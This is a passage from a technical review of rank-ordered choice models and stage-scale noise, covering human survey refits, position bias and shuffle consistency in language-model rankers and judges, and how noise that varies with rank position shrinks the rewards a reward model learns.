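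If Plackett-Luce held, the same rewards would also predict the second picks. The next table compares the first and second picks. Its last column shows the reward gap implied by the second picks divided by the gap implied by the first picks. An analyst would infer this ratio as the stage scale from that pair.

| First pick | Second pick | Predicted | Actual | Implied stage scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
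| A | B over C | 78% | 69% | 0.62 |
| B | A over C | 90% | 80% | 0.63 |
| C | A over B | 72% | 71% | 0.97 |

The second picks look much less reliable in the two common cases. A full-ranking fit has to fit both stages with the same coefficients, which tend to 1.845 for A and 0.882 for B. These are 17% and 31% smaller than in the top-choice fit. The full-ranking fit also predicts first choices less well, giving C a 10% chance of coming first when the true figure is 7%.

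With enough rankings, the likelihood-ratio test would detect this. If 96 rankings fell in exactly these proportions, the statistic would be about 1.8, well below the threshold of 5.99. The statistic grows in proportion to the number of rankings, so 960 would give about 18, and an analyst would conclude with great confidence that people had ranked incoherently.

The full-ranking fit shrinks the coefficients but preserves the relative spacing of the three items better than the top-choice fit does. A's true reward is twice B's, and the estimated ratio is 2.09 in the full-ranking fit and 1.74 in the top-choice fit. This matters to anyone who plans to rescale the rewards.

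The example can also account for coefficients that grow with rank depth, which extra noise alone could not explain. If B is the zero point instead of C, A's coefficient rises from 0.940 in the top-choice fit to 0.963 in the full-ranking fit, while C's shrinks from −1.273 to −0.882. Ben-Akiva and colleagues found a similar mix of growing and shrinking coefficients in real rankings. People may have changed their criteria partway down the list, but such a mix can arise even if they didn't.

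### How often the test misleads

Yan and Yoo then simulated 10,000 finite samples for each combination of noise type and sample size. Every simulated ranker sorted by a single set of scores. The table shows how often the test rejected equal coefficients at the 5% level for the same three rewards, and the average estimate of the second-stage scale in samples of 500.

| Noise | 100 rankings | 300 rankings | 500 rankings | Second stage scale |
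|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | 6% | 5% | 5% | 1.01 |
| Uniform | 22% | 55% | 79% | 0.65 |
| Normal | 20% | 54% | 78% | 0.67 |
| Logistic | 21% | 55% | 77% | 0.67 |
| Two-humped mixture | 64% | 98% | 100% | 0.46 |

The test works as intended when the noise is Gumbel, but when the noise is normal, which most people would consider an equally natural assumption, 78% of samples of 500 lead to a false finding of incoherence. Larger samples make this error more common, because the test is correctly rejecting Gumbel noise and the analyst mistakes that rejection for evidence of incoherence.

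Longer lists produce what looks like progressive fatigue. In simulated rankings of five items described by three features, again with normal noise and 500 rankings, the estimated scales for the stages after the first were 0.82, 0.71 and 0.63. A third experiment used realistic coefficients from a survey about electricity suppliers to simulate 1,195 rankings of four suppliers. The scales fell to 0.75 and 0.59, and the test on the full ranking rejected equal coefficients in 99% of samples.

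The drift across ranks is larger when the rewards determine less of the ranking. It shrank when Yan and Yoo scaled the true coefficients up, so that noise mattered less, and grew when they scaled them down. The drift should therefore be largest in rankings of responses that are close in quality.

Simulations show that the wrong noise model can produce the pattern, but they don't show that it did so in any particular survey. Horse racing offers a rough check, because no judge ranks the horses and so a judge's boredom can't affect the finishing order. Plackett-Luce is called the Harville model when applied to races. Rival models by Henery and Stern assume that running times follow normal and gamma distributions, respectively, and *The Application of Ranking Probability Models to Racetrack Betting* reports that they fit finishing orders from Hong Kong, the Meadowlands and Japan better than Harville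 does. The software manual *Package {ohenery}* describes a version of the Henery model that keeps the usual formula for the winner and adds another parameter for the remaining places, much like a stage scale. Races may still involve something like carelessness, since jockeys may ease off once the prizes are out of reach.

### Two surveys refitted with normal noise

Nair, Bhat and colleagues tested the objection on real rankings in *On the use of probit based models for ranking data analysis* (2019), using the rank-ordered probit, a random utility model with normal noise. In this model, the probability of a ranking is the joint probability that every item's score exceeds the next item's, and it cannot be split into independent picks. For $K$ items, this is a normal probability in $K-1$ dimensions that has to be approximated numerically, and the computation required long discouraged use of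 the model.

They also added stage scales to the probit. The probability of the second pick given the first is the probability of both picks in that order, divided by the probability of the first pick. The stage scale multiplies the rewards inside this conditional probability, which already accounts for the dependence on the first pick. A scale of 1 therefore means that the second pick is as reliable as it would be from a coherent ranker with normally distributed noise.

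The first survey asked 91 Dutch students to rank six gaming platforms. In the second, from 2002, Hong Kong minibus operators gave 903 responses, each ranking four hypothetical buses that differed in fuel, price, range and other features. The table shows the stage scales, converted from the logarithms in the online supplement by Nair and colleagues.

| Survey and pick | Scale with Gumbel noise | Scale with normal noise |
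|---|---|---|
| Gaming platforms, 2nd | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Gaming platforms, 3rd | 0.66 | 1.16 |
| Gaming platforms, 4th | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| Gaming platforms, 5th | 0.25 | 0.68 |
| Buses, 2nd | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Buses, 3rd | 0.18 | 0.43 |

For the students, three of the four Gumbel scales differed from 1 at the 10% significance level, and none of the normal scales came close to doing so. Nair and colleagues took this as very strong evidence that the wrong noise model, rather than unreliable ranking, had caused the shrinkage. A sample of 91 students is too small to support that strong a claim. With normal noise, the standard errors give a 95% interval of about 0.17 to 2.7 for the fifth pick's scale, so the data are compatible with a last pick that is six times as noisy as the first or one that is much more reliable.

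The bus survey is more informative, and the decline remained there with normal noise. The interval for the third pick runs from 0.27 to 0.69, so the operators' choice between the last two buses was noisier than coherent ranking with normal noise would produce. But assuming Gumbel noise would have put the noise at the last pick at more than five times that at the first, while the probit estimate is a little over twice. On the logarithmic scale, switching to normal noise removed about 70% of the apparent decline at the second pick and half of it at the third.

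The remaining decline may come from carelessness, but the probit fits also used the same coefficients for every operator. Some operators may care mostly about range and others mostly about price, and these differences could produce an apparent decline here, as they could among the doctors.

Assuming normal noise can also bias the results. Nair and colleagues simulated rankings of eight items with four types of noise, using 50 samples of 500 rankings for each type. When the noise was normal, uniform or logistic, the probit coefficients changed far less with rank depth than the Plackett-Luce coefficients. When it was Gumbel, the probit coefficients grew with depth. If people's noise were Gumbel and their lower picks were careless, the two effects could cancel in a probit fit and leave the scales near 1. But in both surveys the probit fit the rankings significantly better than the logit, which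 makes normal noise the more credible choice there.

### Working up from the bottom

Plackett-Luce also assumes that the ranker chooses items from best to worst. A ranker who instead removes the worst item, then the worst of the rest, follows a different model even if every removal is equally reliable. Allison and Christakis explain that the models differ because the Gumbel distribution is asymmetric. Reversing the ranking also reverses the noise, so its long tail points the other way. Normal noise is symmetric, so a probit model gives the same answer whether the ranking starts with the best item or the worst.

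In the example with rewards 2, 1 and 0, if a ranker removes items from the bottom, each with probability proportional to $e^{-r}$, it removes C first with probability 0.665 and then B with probability 0.731. The order A, B, C therefore has probability 0.486, the same as in the usual model, but the probabilities of the other orders change. A now finishes first 70% of the time, B 24% and C 5%. An analyst using the usual model would estimate from these first places that B's reward exceeds C's by 1.52. Among the rankings with A on top, B beats C 69% of the time, which implies a gap of only 0.81. The second pick appears to be about twice as noisy as the first, although the ranker was equally careful at both steps.

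An example in Stata's manual fits a model to the same rankings of job applicants twice, once from the top down and once from the bottom up. With the signs flipped to match, the coefficient for good grades is 1.98 from the top and 1.21 from the bottom. The coefficient for a year of work experience barely changes, from 2.32 to 2.15. The coefficient for an education that suits the job changes sign, from −0.16 to 0.12, though it is small both times. According to the manual, the difference is not usually important, and there is no advice on which direction to choose. The direction does matter in a test for carelessness, because it can create the drift that the test is meant to detect, and few datasets record how people did the ranking.

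### Telling the two causes apart

A better-fitting model only partly answers the question, because careless ranking with Gumbel noise and careful ranking with normal noise can look almost the same. In the three-item example with normal noise, the second picks imply a stage scale of 0.67 when A came first, 0.67 when B did, and about 0.6 when C did. A Plackett-Luce model with a true second-stage scale of 0.67 would give nearly the same rankings. But the two models make different assumptions about the ranker. Yan and Yoo point out that no noise distribution for a single set of scores leads to stage-specific coefficients. Those coefficients require a ranker who judges the remaining items afresh at every pick.

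*Semiparametric Estimation of the Random Utility Model with Rank-Ordered Choice Data* (Yan and Yoo, 2019) presents an estimator that doesn't require specifying the noise distribution. It chooses the coefficients that order as many pairs as possible the way people ranked them. It assumes only that the better item in any pair is ranked higher more often than not, so the noise can have almost any shape and can differ from person to person.

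In simulations of six kinds of rankers, the new estimator was the only method tested that converged on the truth for all six when given full rankings. In one case the noise was normally distributed but some people had more of it than others. The probit missed a key coefficient by 37% to 45%, while the new estimator was within 1%. However, halving the new estimator's error takes about eight times as many rankings, compared with four times for ordinary methods, although a smoothed version does somewhat better. The estimator also needs at least one feature that varies continuously over a wide range, which many surveys do not provide.

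This estimator is better at protecting the coefficients from noise than at showing whether rankers were careless. Its main condition holds whether or not people lose concentration, because careless lower picks usually still favor the better item. Analysts also can't test for carelessness by running the estimator at several rank depths and looking for drift, because it tolerates fewer kinds of noise when the rankings are incomplete. Yan and Yoo conclude that a proper test needs a method that is equally robust at every depth, and they leave that to future work.

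Having people rank the same items twice can help separate careless picks from settled taste, which a single round of rankings cannot do. Much of what a random utility model counts as noise may be stable personal taste that the analyst has not measured. Someone with unusual but settled tastes will give the same ranking both times, at the bottom as well as the top, even if the pooled data show a falling stage scale, whereas careless picks will not repeat. A retest has to allow for items that a person values almost equally, since these change places easily at any rank.

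Showing some pairs on their own would deal with that problem. If a ranker sorts by one set of scores, the chance that B beats C depends only on their two scores, so it is the same whether they appear alone or in a longer list, whatever the shape of the noise. Careless lower picks make the two chances differ. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and a second stage scale of 0.5, B beats C 73% of the time alone but only 66% of the time in the list of three. About 630 answers of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

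The comparison has to include every list, even those headed by B or C. With the uniform noise in Yan and Yoo's example, a coherent ranker prefers B to C 72% of the time overall but 69% of the time when A is on top, so an analyst who kept only the lists headed by A would wrongly infer a small decline. The presence of A could also change how people judge B and C, for instance by making a shared fault more obvious. Lists and pairs would then give different results even if people ranked just as carefully, so a difference between them would rule out a single fixed set of scores but wouldn't prove that anyone was careless.

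## Are language models less consistent at some rank positions?

Language models often rank the same items differently when the input order changes. Researchers have measured this mostly for whole rankings or for the top choice, and no published study seems to report how consistently a model fills each rank position. Some indirect evidence suggests that the lower picks are noisier, but studies of language models as judges suggest that they may be unable to tell the best candidates apart, which would make the top picks noisier.

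### How a language model ranks a list

In a typical prompt, such as the one in *Learning from Emptiness* (2026), the model gets a search query and numbered passages, and must list the numbers from most to least relevant. The model writes one number at a time, and each choice can depend on the choices before it. The method in *Leveraging Passage Embeddings for Efficient Listwise Reranking with Large Language Models* (2024) also restricts the model at each step to the passages it hasn't yet picked, which closely resembles the stages of the Plackett-Luce model.

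*LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (2026) describes a shortcut that some systems use because writing out a long ranking is slow. Before a model writes the first passage number, it gives every possible number a score, and sorting the passages by those scores produces a full ranking. The scores reflect how likely the model is to name each passage first, but they also determine the order of lower-ranked passages, such as the sixth and seventh.

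Display order matters partly because most language models process text in one direction, so when they process an item, they can use the items shown earlier but not those shown later. *ResRank* (2026) gives this explanation for a search model whose average score on BEIR, a collection of search benchmarks, fell by more than 6 points when it received the passages in reverse order. Random order produced a score in between.

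Language models can be inconsistent even when the input isn't shuffled. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) sent identical comparisons to four judge models ten times each, with random word sampling switched off. Between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts changed, depending on the judge. Ayyagari suspects small rounding differences on shared cloud servers but did not isolate the cause.

### Twenty shuffles of the same list

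*Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (Bito, Ren and He, 2026) reports the most detailed measurements of how display order affects rankings. Three small models, Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, ranked lists of films and books to recommend, with each list shown in 20 shuffled orders. The rankings came from the models' scores for the item labels, so the same input always gave the same ranking, and only display order could change it.

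Bito and colleagues used three measures:

- **Agreement between rankings** is the average Kendall's tau over pairs of rankings. Tau is the share of item pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.
- **Global incoherence** starts from $q(i,j)$, the share of the 20 rankings that put item $i$ above item $j$. The measure looks for the single ranking that best fits all these shares, and reports the average share that contradicts it.
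- **Pairwise instability** groups display positions into regions, such as the head, middle and tail of the list. For each combination of regions, it finds how often $i$ beats $j$ when the two items appear there, and then subtracts the lowest figure from the highest.

The table gives the results for lists of 25 items, as ranges over the three models and two datasets.

| Method | Model passes per list | Agreement (tau) | Global incoherence | Pairwise instability |
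|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single ranking | 1 | 0.58–0.70 | 0.10–0.14 | 0.39–0.54 |
| Three shuffles combined | 3 | 0.72–0.80 | 0.07–0.09 | 0.24–0.33 |
| One item at a time, with reshuffling | 25 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.06–0.08 | 0.19–0.27 |
| STELLA, a correction for display position | up to 10 | 0.06–0.12 | 0.33–0.39 | 0.83–0.89 |

A tau of 0.58 means that the rankings from two shuffles put 79% of pairs in the same order, and a tau of 0.70 means 85%. A list of 25 items has 300 pairs, so a new shuffle reverses the order of roughly 45 to 63 of them.

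The pairwise figures probably overstate the effect of display position. Three regions give nine combinations, so each gets only about two of the 20 rankings. If a model puts $i$ above $j$ 90% of the time wherever they appear, there is an 88% chance of at least one reversal in 20 rankings, and one reversal in a group of two or three is enough to produce a score of a third to a half. The differences between methods are more informative than the absolute scores.

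STELLA shows that agreement across the whole list can reveal little about the top. It put a relevant item in the first five places more often than any other method, for all three models on both datasets, yet its rankings barely agreed with one another. It learns only from the item that comes top in each shuffle. The agreement is probably low because STELLA has almost no information about items that never come top, and orders them nearly arbitrarily.

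Models with similar ranking quality can also differ in stability. *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* (2026) compared five trained versions of a passage scorer whose ranking quality differed by at most 0.010. Over ten shuffles, the sets of passages that one version kept had an average overlap of 0.656, compared with 0.835 for another version.

### Why picking one item at a time helps

The one-at-a-time method shows the model a shuffled list, records only the item it ranks first, removes that item, and repeats with the rest reshuffled. In a single ranking, an item shown in an unfavorable position is at a disadvantage against all 24 others at once and can fall many places. Reshuffling limits that disadvantage to one pick. Each rank also goes to the item the model puts first among those remaining, so the lower ranks no longer depend on leftover scores.

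The first pick is the same under both methods, because each takes the top item from one shuffled list, so the whole gain in agreement must come from the later picks. This is the closest these results come to evidence about rank position, and it suggests that a single pass orders the lower items less consistently than the model could.

However, this doesn't show that the model's lower picks have a stage scale below 1. If display order acted like independent Gumbel noise with a constant spread, reshuffling would not help, because each Plackett-Luce stage is already, in effect, a fresh choice. Reshuffling does help with other noise, as in Yan and Yoo's three-item example with uniform noise, where redrawing the noise before the second pick raises the expected tau between two rankings from 0.32 to 0.35. So some of the gain in the 25-item lists may come from the shape of the noise, and some from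 the remaining lists getting shorter.

One-at-a-time picking also may not be the most consistent use of 25 passes. If item quality and display noise are both normally distributed, and the noise is independent between shuffles, then Llama's observed tau of 0.64 for a single ranking on the film lists implies about 0.78 for an average of three shuffles and 0.92 for an average of 25. The actual figure for three was 0.75, so 0.92 is probably too high, but the true figure could be well below that and still exceed the 0.83 that one-at-a-time picking achieved.

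### Can two shuffles show which lists are unreliable?

Du (2026), in *When Does Permutation Instability Generalize?*, tested whether a list's instability across two shuffles predicts its instability across others. If it does, one could rank each list twice and treat the lists whose rankings differ most as unreliable. Two 7-billion-parameter models ranked lists of 20 items, 1,113 from the film site MovieLens and 339 from the video dataset KuaiRec. Du converted each ranking into weights that are largest for first place, decrease down to tenth place and are zero below that, and measured instability as the variance of those weights across shuffles.

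Instability in the first two shuffles barely predicted instability in four new ones, with correlations from −0.06 to 0.28 across the two models and two datasets. When the four shuffles included the first two, the correlations rose to between 0.60 and 0.72.

Simple algebra explains much of the difference. Call the variance over two shuffles $V_2$ and the variance over four $V_4$. If the four shuffles consist of pairs $A$ and $B$, whose average weights are $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$, then

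$$V_4 = \tfrac{1}{2}V_2(A) + \tfrac{1}{2}V_2(B) + \tfrac{1}{4}\lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert^2 .$$

The instability of pair $A$ is part of the quantity it is supposed to predict, so a test with shared shuffles is a poor guide to how well it would predict that quantity on new shuffles. This overlap doesn't guarantee a high correlation, because the other terms could offset it.

A weak correlation doesn't mean that the models were stable, or that every list was equally unstable, because the difference between two rankings is only a rough estimate of how much a list's rankings vary. Using four shuffles instead of two raised the correlation from 0.28 to 0.42 for Mistral on MovieLens, but made no clear difference in the other three cases. Two shuffles gave some indication of how far a ranking would move when Du combined more shuffles, with correlations from 0.14 to 0.43, but did not reliably indicate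 whether the move improved the ranking.

### Combining shuffles to choose the best answer

Averaging over display orders can also make the top choice more accurate. In *Permutation-Consensus Listwise Judging for Robust Factuality Evaluation*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used 300 questions from the factuality part of RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models and judges. For each question, the judge has to find the most reliable of four candidate answers. They showed the judge the answers in seven orders and combined the results, giving most weight to each answer's average score and average rank.

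| Judge | One order | Seven orders combined | Gain | Questions improved | Questions worsened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 86.00% | 91.33% | 5.33 points | 21 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.33% | 89.67% | 3.33 points | 17 | 7 |

Combining the orders removed over a third of GPT-5.4's errors and about a quarter of Claude's. The evidence is stronger for GPT-5.4, since a split as uneven as 17 to 7 would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The final estimates average three runs of the seven-order procedure, so the combined column uses 21 judgments per question. In a separate check, repeating the original order several times gave no stable gain, so the benefit came from changing the order rather than asking more often.

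These results show that display order can affect rank position 1 even with much stronger models than those of Bito and colleagues. They don't show whether the other three positions were more or less affected. Shuffling can't expose errors the judge makes in every order. Huang and colleagues note that errors from different orders are likely to be correlated, because the judge, question and answers stay the same.

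*One Pass, Any Order* (Bito, Ren and He, 2026) describes a redesigned ranker that prevents candidates from influencing one another's scores and treats them all as if they occupied the same place in the prompt. It gives the same ranking for every shuffle, even when that ranking is wrong, so agreement between shuffles is only limited evidence of reliability.

Coherence within one run also doesn't guarantee agreement between runs. In *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026), models compared people in pairs to decide who should get housing or emergency care first. The Llama model produced the fewest cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, but the Qwen model's final rankings agreed most from run to run. A model that writes out a whole ranking can't produce a cycle, so a single list always looks coherent.

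### Measuring consistency at each rank position

None of these studies gives agreement separately for first place, second place and so on. Repeated rankings contain all the information needed to calculate it. Suppose a model ranks responses A, B, C and D in ten shuffled orders, with these results:

| Ranking | Times |
|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 3 |
| A, B, D, C | 2 |
| A, C, B, D | 3 |
| A, C, D, B | 1 |
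| B, A, C, D | 1 |

The simplest measure of consistency is how often two rankings put the same response in a given place. Ten rankings make 45 pairs. A came first nine times and B once, so 36 of the 45 pairs, or 80%, have the same response in first place.

A second measure follows the stages of the Plackett-Luce model, comparing picks only between rankings that had the same responses left to choose from. Of the 36 pairs of rankings that agree on first place, 16 (44%) also agree on the second pick. Of the 21 pairs that had the same two responses left for the third pick, 10 (48%) agree on it.

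| Rank position | Same response in this place | Same pick from the same remaining responses | Chance level for that pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 25% |
| 2 | 36% | 44% | 33% |
| 3 | 27% | 48% | 50% |
| 4 | 49% | no pick left | no pick left |

Last place looks more consistent than second or third place by the first measure, but the second measure shows that the pick deciding last place is no more consistent than a coin toss. Both results are correct, because D lost the first two stages in every ranking and so usually finished last, however consistent the third pick was. The second measure is more relevant to training a reward model, because the likelihood contains one factor for each stage.

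As with people, an analyst would still have to tell noisy picks from close ones. Ten rankings of one list are also far too few. A real study would average over hundreds of lists and calculate its margins of error by resampling whole lists, because the 45 pairs formed from each list's ten rankings overlap. Du's result also suggests that if some shuffles point to a weak rank position, the analyst should confirm it with different shuffles. Du's supplement includes the individual rankings, so someone could do these calculations without running the models again.

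Three studies come close to measuring consistency at each rank. The closest, by Ayyagari, ranked ten language models by average score rather than ranking individual responses. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, the same models took the top places in all ten reruns, while two in the middle sometimes swapped. Two Claude Sonnet judges were noisier, and which models were in the top three or top five changed in about half of the comparisons between reruns.

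A steady top with a shifting middle is weak evidence about the judge, because the ends of a ranking look steadier even when nothing distinguishes them, whether a person or a model did the ranking. In *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a table of 21 methods showed this pattern under small changes to the scores, but so did tables of randomly drawn scores. In the random tables, the top method changed rank 33% to 36% of the time, the middle ones 70% to 78%, and the bottom one 28% to 29%.

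*EviRank* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined a model's confidence at each rank, not its consistency. In rankings of 20 grocery products, the model mostly gave its choice a probability between 0.05 and 0.15, even when it put the right product first, and this probability changed little further down the list. Yan and colleagues consider these probabilities badly calibrated, so their similarity across ranks is poor evidence of whether noise is also roughly equal across ranks.

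In the third study, *More Efficient LLM Reranking with Whole-Pool, Setwise, Long-Context Language Models* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), nine models ranked 100 search results by repeatedly picking the best remaining passage, the worst, or both. On a measure of the whole ranking that gives more weight to the top places, picking the best scored 0.552, picking both 0.541, and picking the worst 0.515. For the first ten places alone, picking the best scored 0.645 and picking the worst 0.568.

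Models may therefore be worse at naming the worst item than the best. But in a list of 100 search results, many are likely to be about equally useless, so there may be no clear worst one. The method also can't recover a good passage once the model has mistakenly discarded it. The scores measure accuracy rather than repeatability. The gap between them was also smaller for the largest Qwen model, at 0.579 against 0.562.

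### Could the noise be at the top?

Researchers who evaluate search systems have raised the opposite concern. Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, cite work by Clarke and Dietz which found that language-model judges agree poorly with people about which systems perform best, a problem that high overall agreement can hide. If language models also agree poorly with people about which responses are best, the first pick in a ranking could be the noisiest.

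Balog and colleagues tested judges from Google's Gemini family, now several generations old, on six search rankings built from human relevance labels. One ranking was perfect, and the others contained deliberate errors. When scored with the human labels, every pair of rankings differed by a statistically significant amount. The three larger judges ordered 12 of the 15 pairs correctly on one dataset and 14 on the other, and all three put the perfect ranking first on both. They only misordered rankings whose human-based scores were within 0.03 of each other, so the closeness of the scores explains the mistakes better than whether the rankings were near the top.

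The judges did much worse when rankings by other language models were included. On the first dataset, the perfect ranking scored 0.892 with human labels and the best language-model ranking scored 0.747. With Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels, they scored 0.864 and 0.947, which reverses the order. An error like this is a bias, and repeating the judgment wouldn't necessarily reveal it.

Some judges also rank different systems first when their instructions are reworded. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) had a judge compare four language models using five wordings of the same instructions. On one question-answering task, GPT-4o ranged from first to third place and a Qwen model from first to fourth. Rankings on other tasks were more stable.

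Part of the difficulty in judging individual responses comes from how developers ask for the judgment. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had a judge separately score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring response gave only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have given over a random choice. The scores were coarse, and 67% of pairs tied. In a test with two responses per prompt, asking the judge to compare them directly raised the figure from 21% to 61%.

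The probabilities a judge model assigns to each score can also contain information that its written score leaves out. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025), GPT-4o scored responses from 1 to 9. In 17% of pairs, both responses had the same most probable score. Averaging all nine scores, weighted by their probabilities, picked the better response in 72% of those ties, compared with 50% for guessing. So some of the apparent noise among the best responses comes from rounding to a single score.

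Closeness in quality between responses probably accounts for much of the rest. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared judges on sets of six answers from six models of different ability, and on sets where all six came from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judges were about three times as inconsistent on the single-model sets. Even the best judges, including GPT-5, failed to keep consistent preferences in nearly a quarter of the difficult cases. The responses ranked to train a reward model often come from a single language model too.

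Which rank positions are less consistent then depends on the responses. If a capable model writes four equally good answers and one broken one, two rankings will agree about the best answer only 25% of the time but nearly always agree about the worst. The Plackett-Luce model predicts this even when every stage scale is 1. If a judge instead recognized poor answers easily but couldn't see real differences between excellent ones, the later picks would be more reliable than the first relative to the gaps in reward, and their stage scales would be above 1. None of these studies estimates stage scales, so neither possibility can be ruled out.

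Errors among the best responses would be especially harmful. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calculates the effect of training a language model on a reward that puts some responses in exactly the wrong order. If the errors affect the best responses, the model's quality collapses as training moves it further from the original. If the reward orders the best 10% correctly and misjudges the rest, the model still comes close to the ideal once training has moved it a moderate distance. The calculation assumes reversed rewards rather than random noise in rankings, so it indicates which errors matter most but not how large they would be.

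## How does noise that varies with rank bias a reward model?

When later picks are noisier than the first, a Plackett-Luce fit with one common scale can account for the extra noise only by moving the rewards closer together. The gaps between the poorer responses usually shrink most, because most comparisons between them come from the noisier picks. Fitting only the top choices avoids this bias, but it discards information that is often useful despite the noise.

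The earlier example shows how this happens. Responses A, B and C have rewards 2, 1 and 0, and the scale is 1 at the first stage and 0.5 at the second. The lower scale makes the second pick noisier, so the probabilities of the two orders that start with the same response are closer together.

| Ranking | Probability with equal scales | Probability with a second-stage scale of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.486 | 0.414 |
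| A, C, B | 0.179 | 0.251 |
| B, A, C | 0.216 | 0.179 |
| B, C, A | 0.029 | 0.066 |
| C, A, B | 0.066 | 0.056 |
| C, B, A | 0.024 | 0.034 |

### What a fit with one scale converges to

As rankings accumulate, a maximum-likelihood fit converges to the rewards that maximize the average log-probability of a ranking. Suppose, for simplicity, that an analyst already knows the rewards are in the proportions 2, 1 and 0 and has to estimate only a common multiplier $c$.

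If the ranker picks response $i$ from a remaining set $S$, that stage adds $c\,r_i - \ln \sum_{j \in S} e^{c r_j}$ to the log-likelihood. The derivative with respect to $c$ is the reward of the response picked, minus the mean reward the model predicts for that pick:

$$m_S(c) = \frac{\sum_{j \in S} r_j e^{c r_j}}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{c r_j}} .$$

Real picks at stage $k$ have a mean reward of $m_{S_k}(\lambda_k)$, where $S_k$ is the set that remains and $\lambda_k$ is the stage scale. The best $c$ therefore satisfies

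$$\sum_k \mathbb{E}\big[m_{S_k}(\lambda_k) - m_{S_k}(c)\big] = 0 .$$

The prediction errors have to cancel across the whole ranking, but they needn't be zero at each stage. In the example, the mean reward is 1.575 for first picks and 0.918 for second picks. A multiplier of 1 predicts 1.575 and 1.073, which is right for the first stage but too high for the second. At $c = 0.79$, the predictions are 1.478 and 1.015. The first is 0.097 too low and the second 0.097 too high, so the errors cancel and 0.79 is the fitted value. The fitted model gives A a 60% chance of coming first, when the true figure is 66.5%.

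The derivative of $m_S(c)$ is the variance of the picked response's reward, so we can rewrite the condition as a weighted average:

$$c = \frac{\sum_k w_k \lambda_k}{\sum_k w_k} .$$

Here $w_k$ is the variance of the picked reward at stage $k$, averaged over the sets that can remain and over scales between $c$ and $\lambda_k$. In the example, the first stage has 58% of the weight and the second has 42%, so the multiplier is $0.58 \times 1 + 0.42 \times 0.5 = 0.79$. The multiplier always lies between the smallest and largest stage scales.

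The all-pairs loss gives a slightly higher multiplier, 0.825, which is the best compromise among the three pairs. With the noisier second stage, A beats B in 72% of rankings (73% under equal scales), B beats C in 66% (73%) and A beats C in 84% (88%). The top-choice fit never uses the second stage, so its multiplier is exactly 1.

The difference between the two fits that use the whole ranking is easiest to see when all the responses have nearly equal rewards. In that case, when $m$ responses remain, the full likelihood gives the next pick a weight proportional to $(m-1)/m$. The all-pairs loss gives it a weight proportional to $m-1$, the number of pairs that the pick settles, so early picks count for more. The table shows the result if every pick after the first has a scale of 0.5.

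| Responses in the list | Weight of first pick, full ranking | Multiplier, full ranking | Weight of first pick, all pairs | Multiplier, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 57% | 0.79 | 67% | 0.83 |
| 4 | 39% | 0.70 | 50% | 0.75 |
| 5 | 29% | 0.65 | 40% | 0.70 |
| 9 | 14% | 0.57 | 22% | 0.61 |

Longer lists shrink the rewards more because the reliable first pick makes up less of the data. With this much extra noise in lists of four to nine responses, like InstructGPT's, the all-pairs loss would pull the rewards towards 0.75 times their true size on lists of four and 0.61 times on lists of nine. A single network trained on all the lists would learn a scale between the two.

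### Why the gap between the poorer responses shrinks most

A reward model can adjust each reward separately, not just scale them all by a common multiplier. The next table gives the rewards that each fit converges to with this freedom.

| Fit | Gap between A and B | Gap between B and C | Chance that A comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 1.00 | 1.00 | 66.5% |
| Top choice | 1.00 | 1.00 | 66.5% |
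| All pairs | 0.97 | 0.68 | 64% |
| Full ranking | 0.98 | 0.60 | 63% |

The gap between A and B barely shrinks, while the gap between B and C shrinks by a third or more, because different picks determine the order of each pair. The first pick determines the order of A and B whenever either comes first, which happens 91% of the time. It determines the order of B and C only 33% of the time. The rest of the time, A comes first, and the second pick, with its scale of 0.5, determines the order of B and C.

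*A Unified Analysis of Likelihood-Based Estimators in the Plackett-Luce Model* (Han and Xu, 2023) shows that the all-pairs fit chooses the rewards so that each response's predicted average rank, taken over the lists that contain it, equals its observed average rank. In the example, the noise moves C's average rank from 2.61 to 2.50 and A's only from 1.39 to 1.43. C therefore gains the most reward relative to the others. The top-choice fit instead matches how often each response comes first, which the noise doesn't affect.

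For the full-ranking fit, the table's values solve the equations that Yan and Yoo derived for three items. Those equations depend only on the probabilities of the six rankings, whatever process produced them, so a coherent ranker whose noise isn't Gumbel can cause similar shrinkage. The better fit can differ, though. In Yan and Yoo's example with uniform noise, fitting the full ranking preserved the relative spacing of the items better than fitting the top choices did, while here fitting the top choices preserves it perfectly.

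The distortion is uneven only when the responses differ enough in quality that some regularly finish near the top and others near the bottom. If all the responses are nearly equal, they are about equally likely to reach the later stages, and every gap shrinks by about the same factor. If the later picks were more reliable than the first, with scales above 1, the gaps would stretch instead, and those at the bottom would stretch most.

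### How the order itself can become wrong

Uneven shrinkage didn't change the order of A, B and C. With the all-pairs loss, the order can't change if the responses always appear in the same lists, each has its own free reward, and the stage scales are positive and never increase from the top of the ranking to the bottom. The better of two responses then still has the better average rank, so it gets the higher reward.

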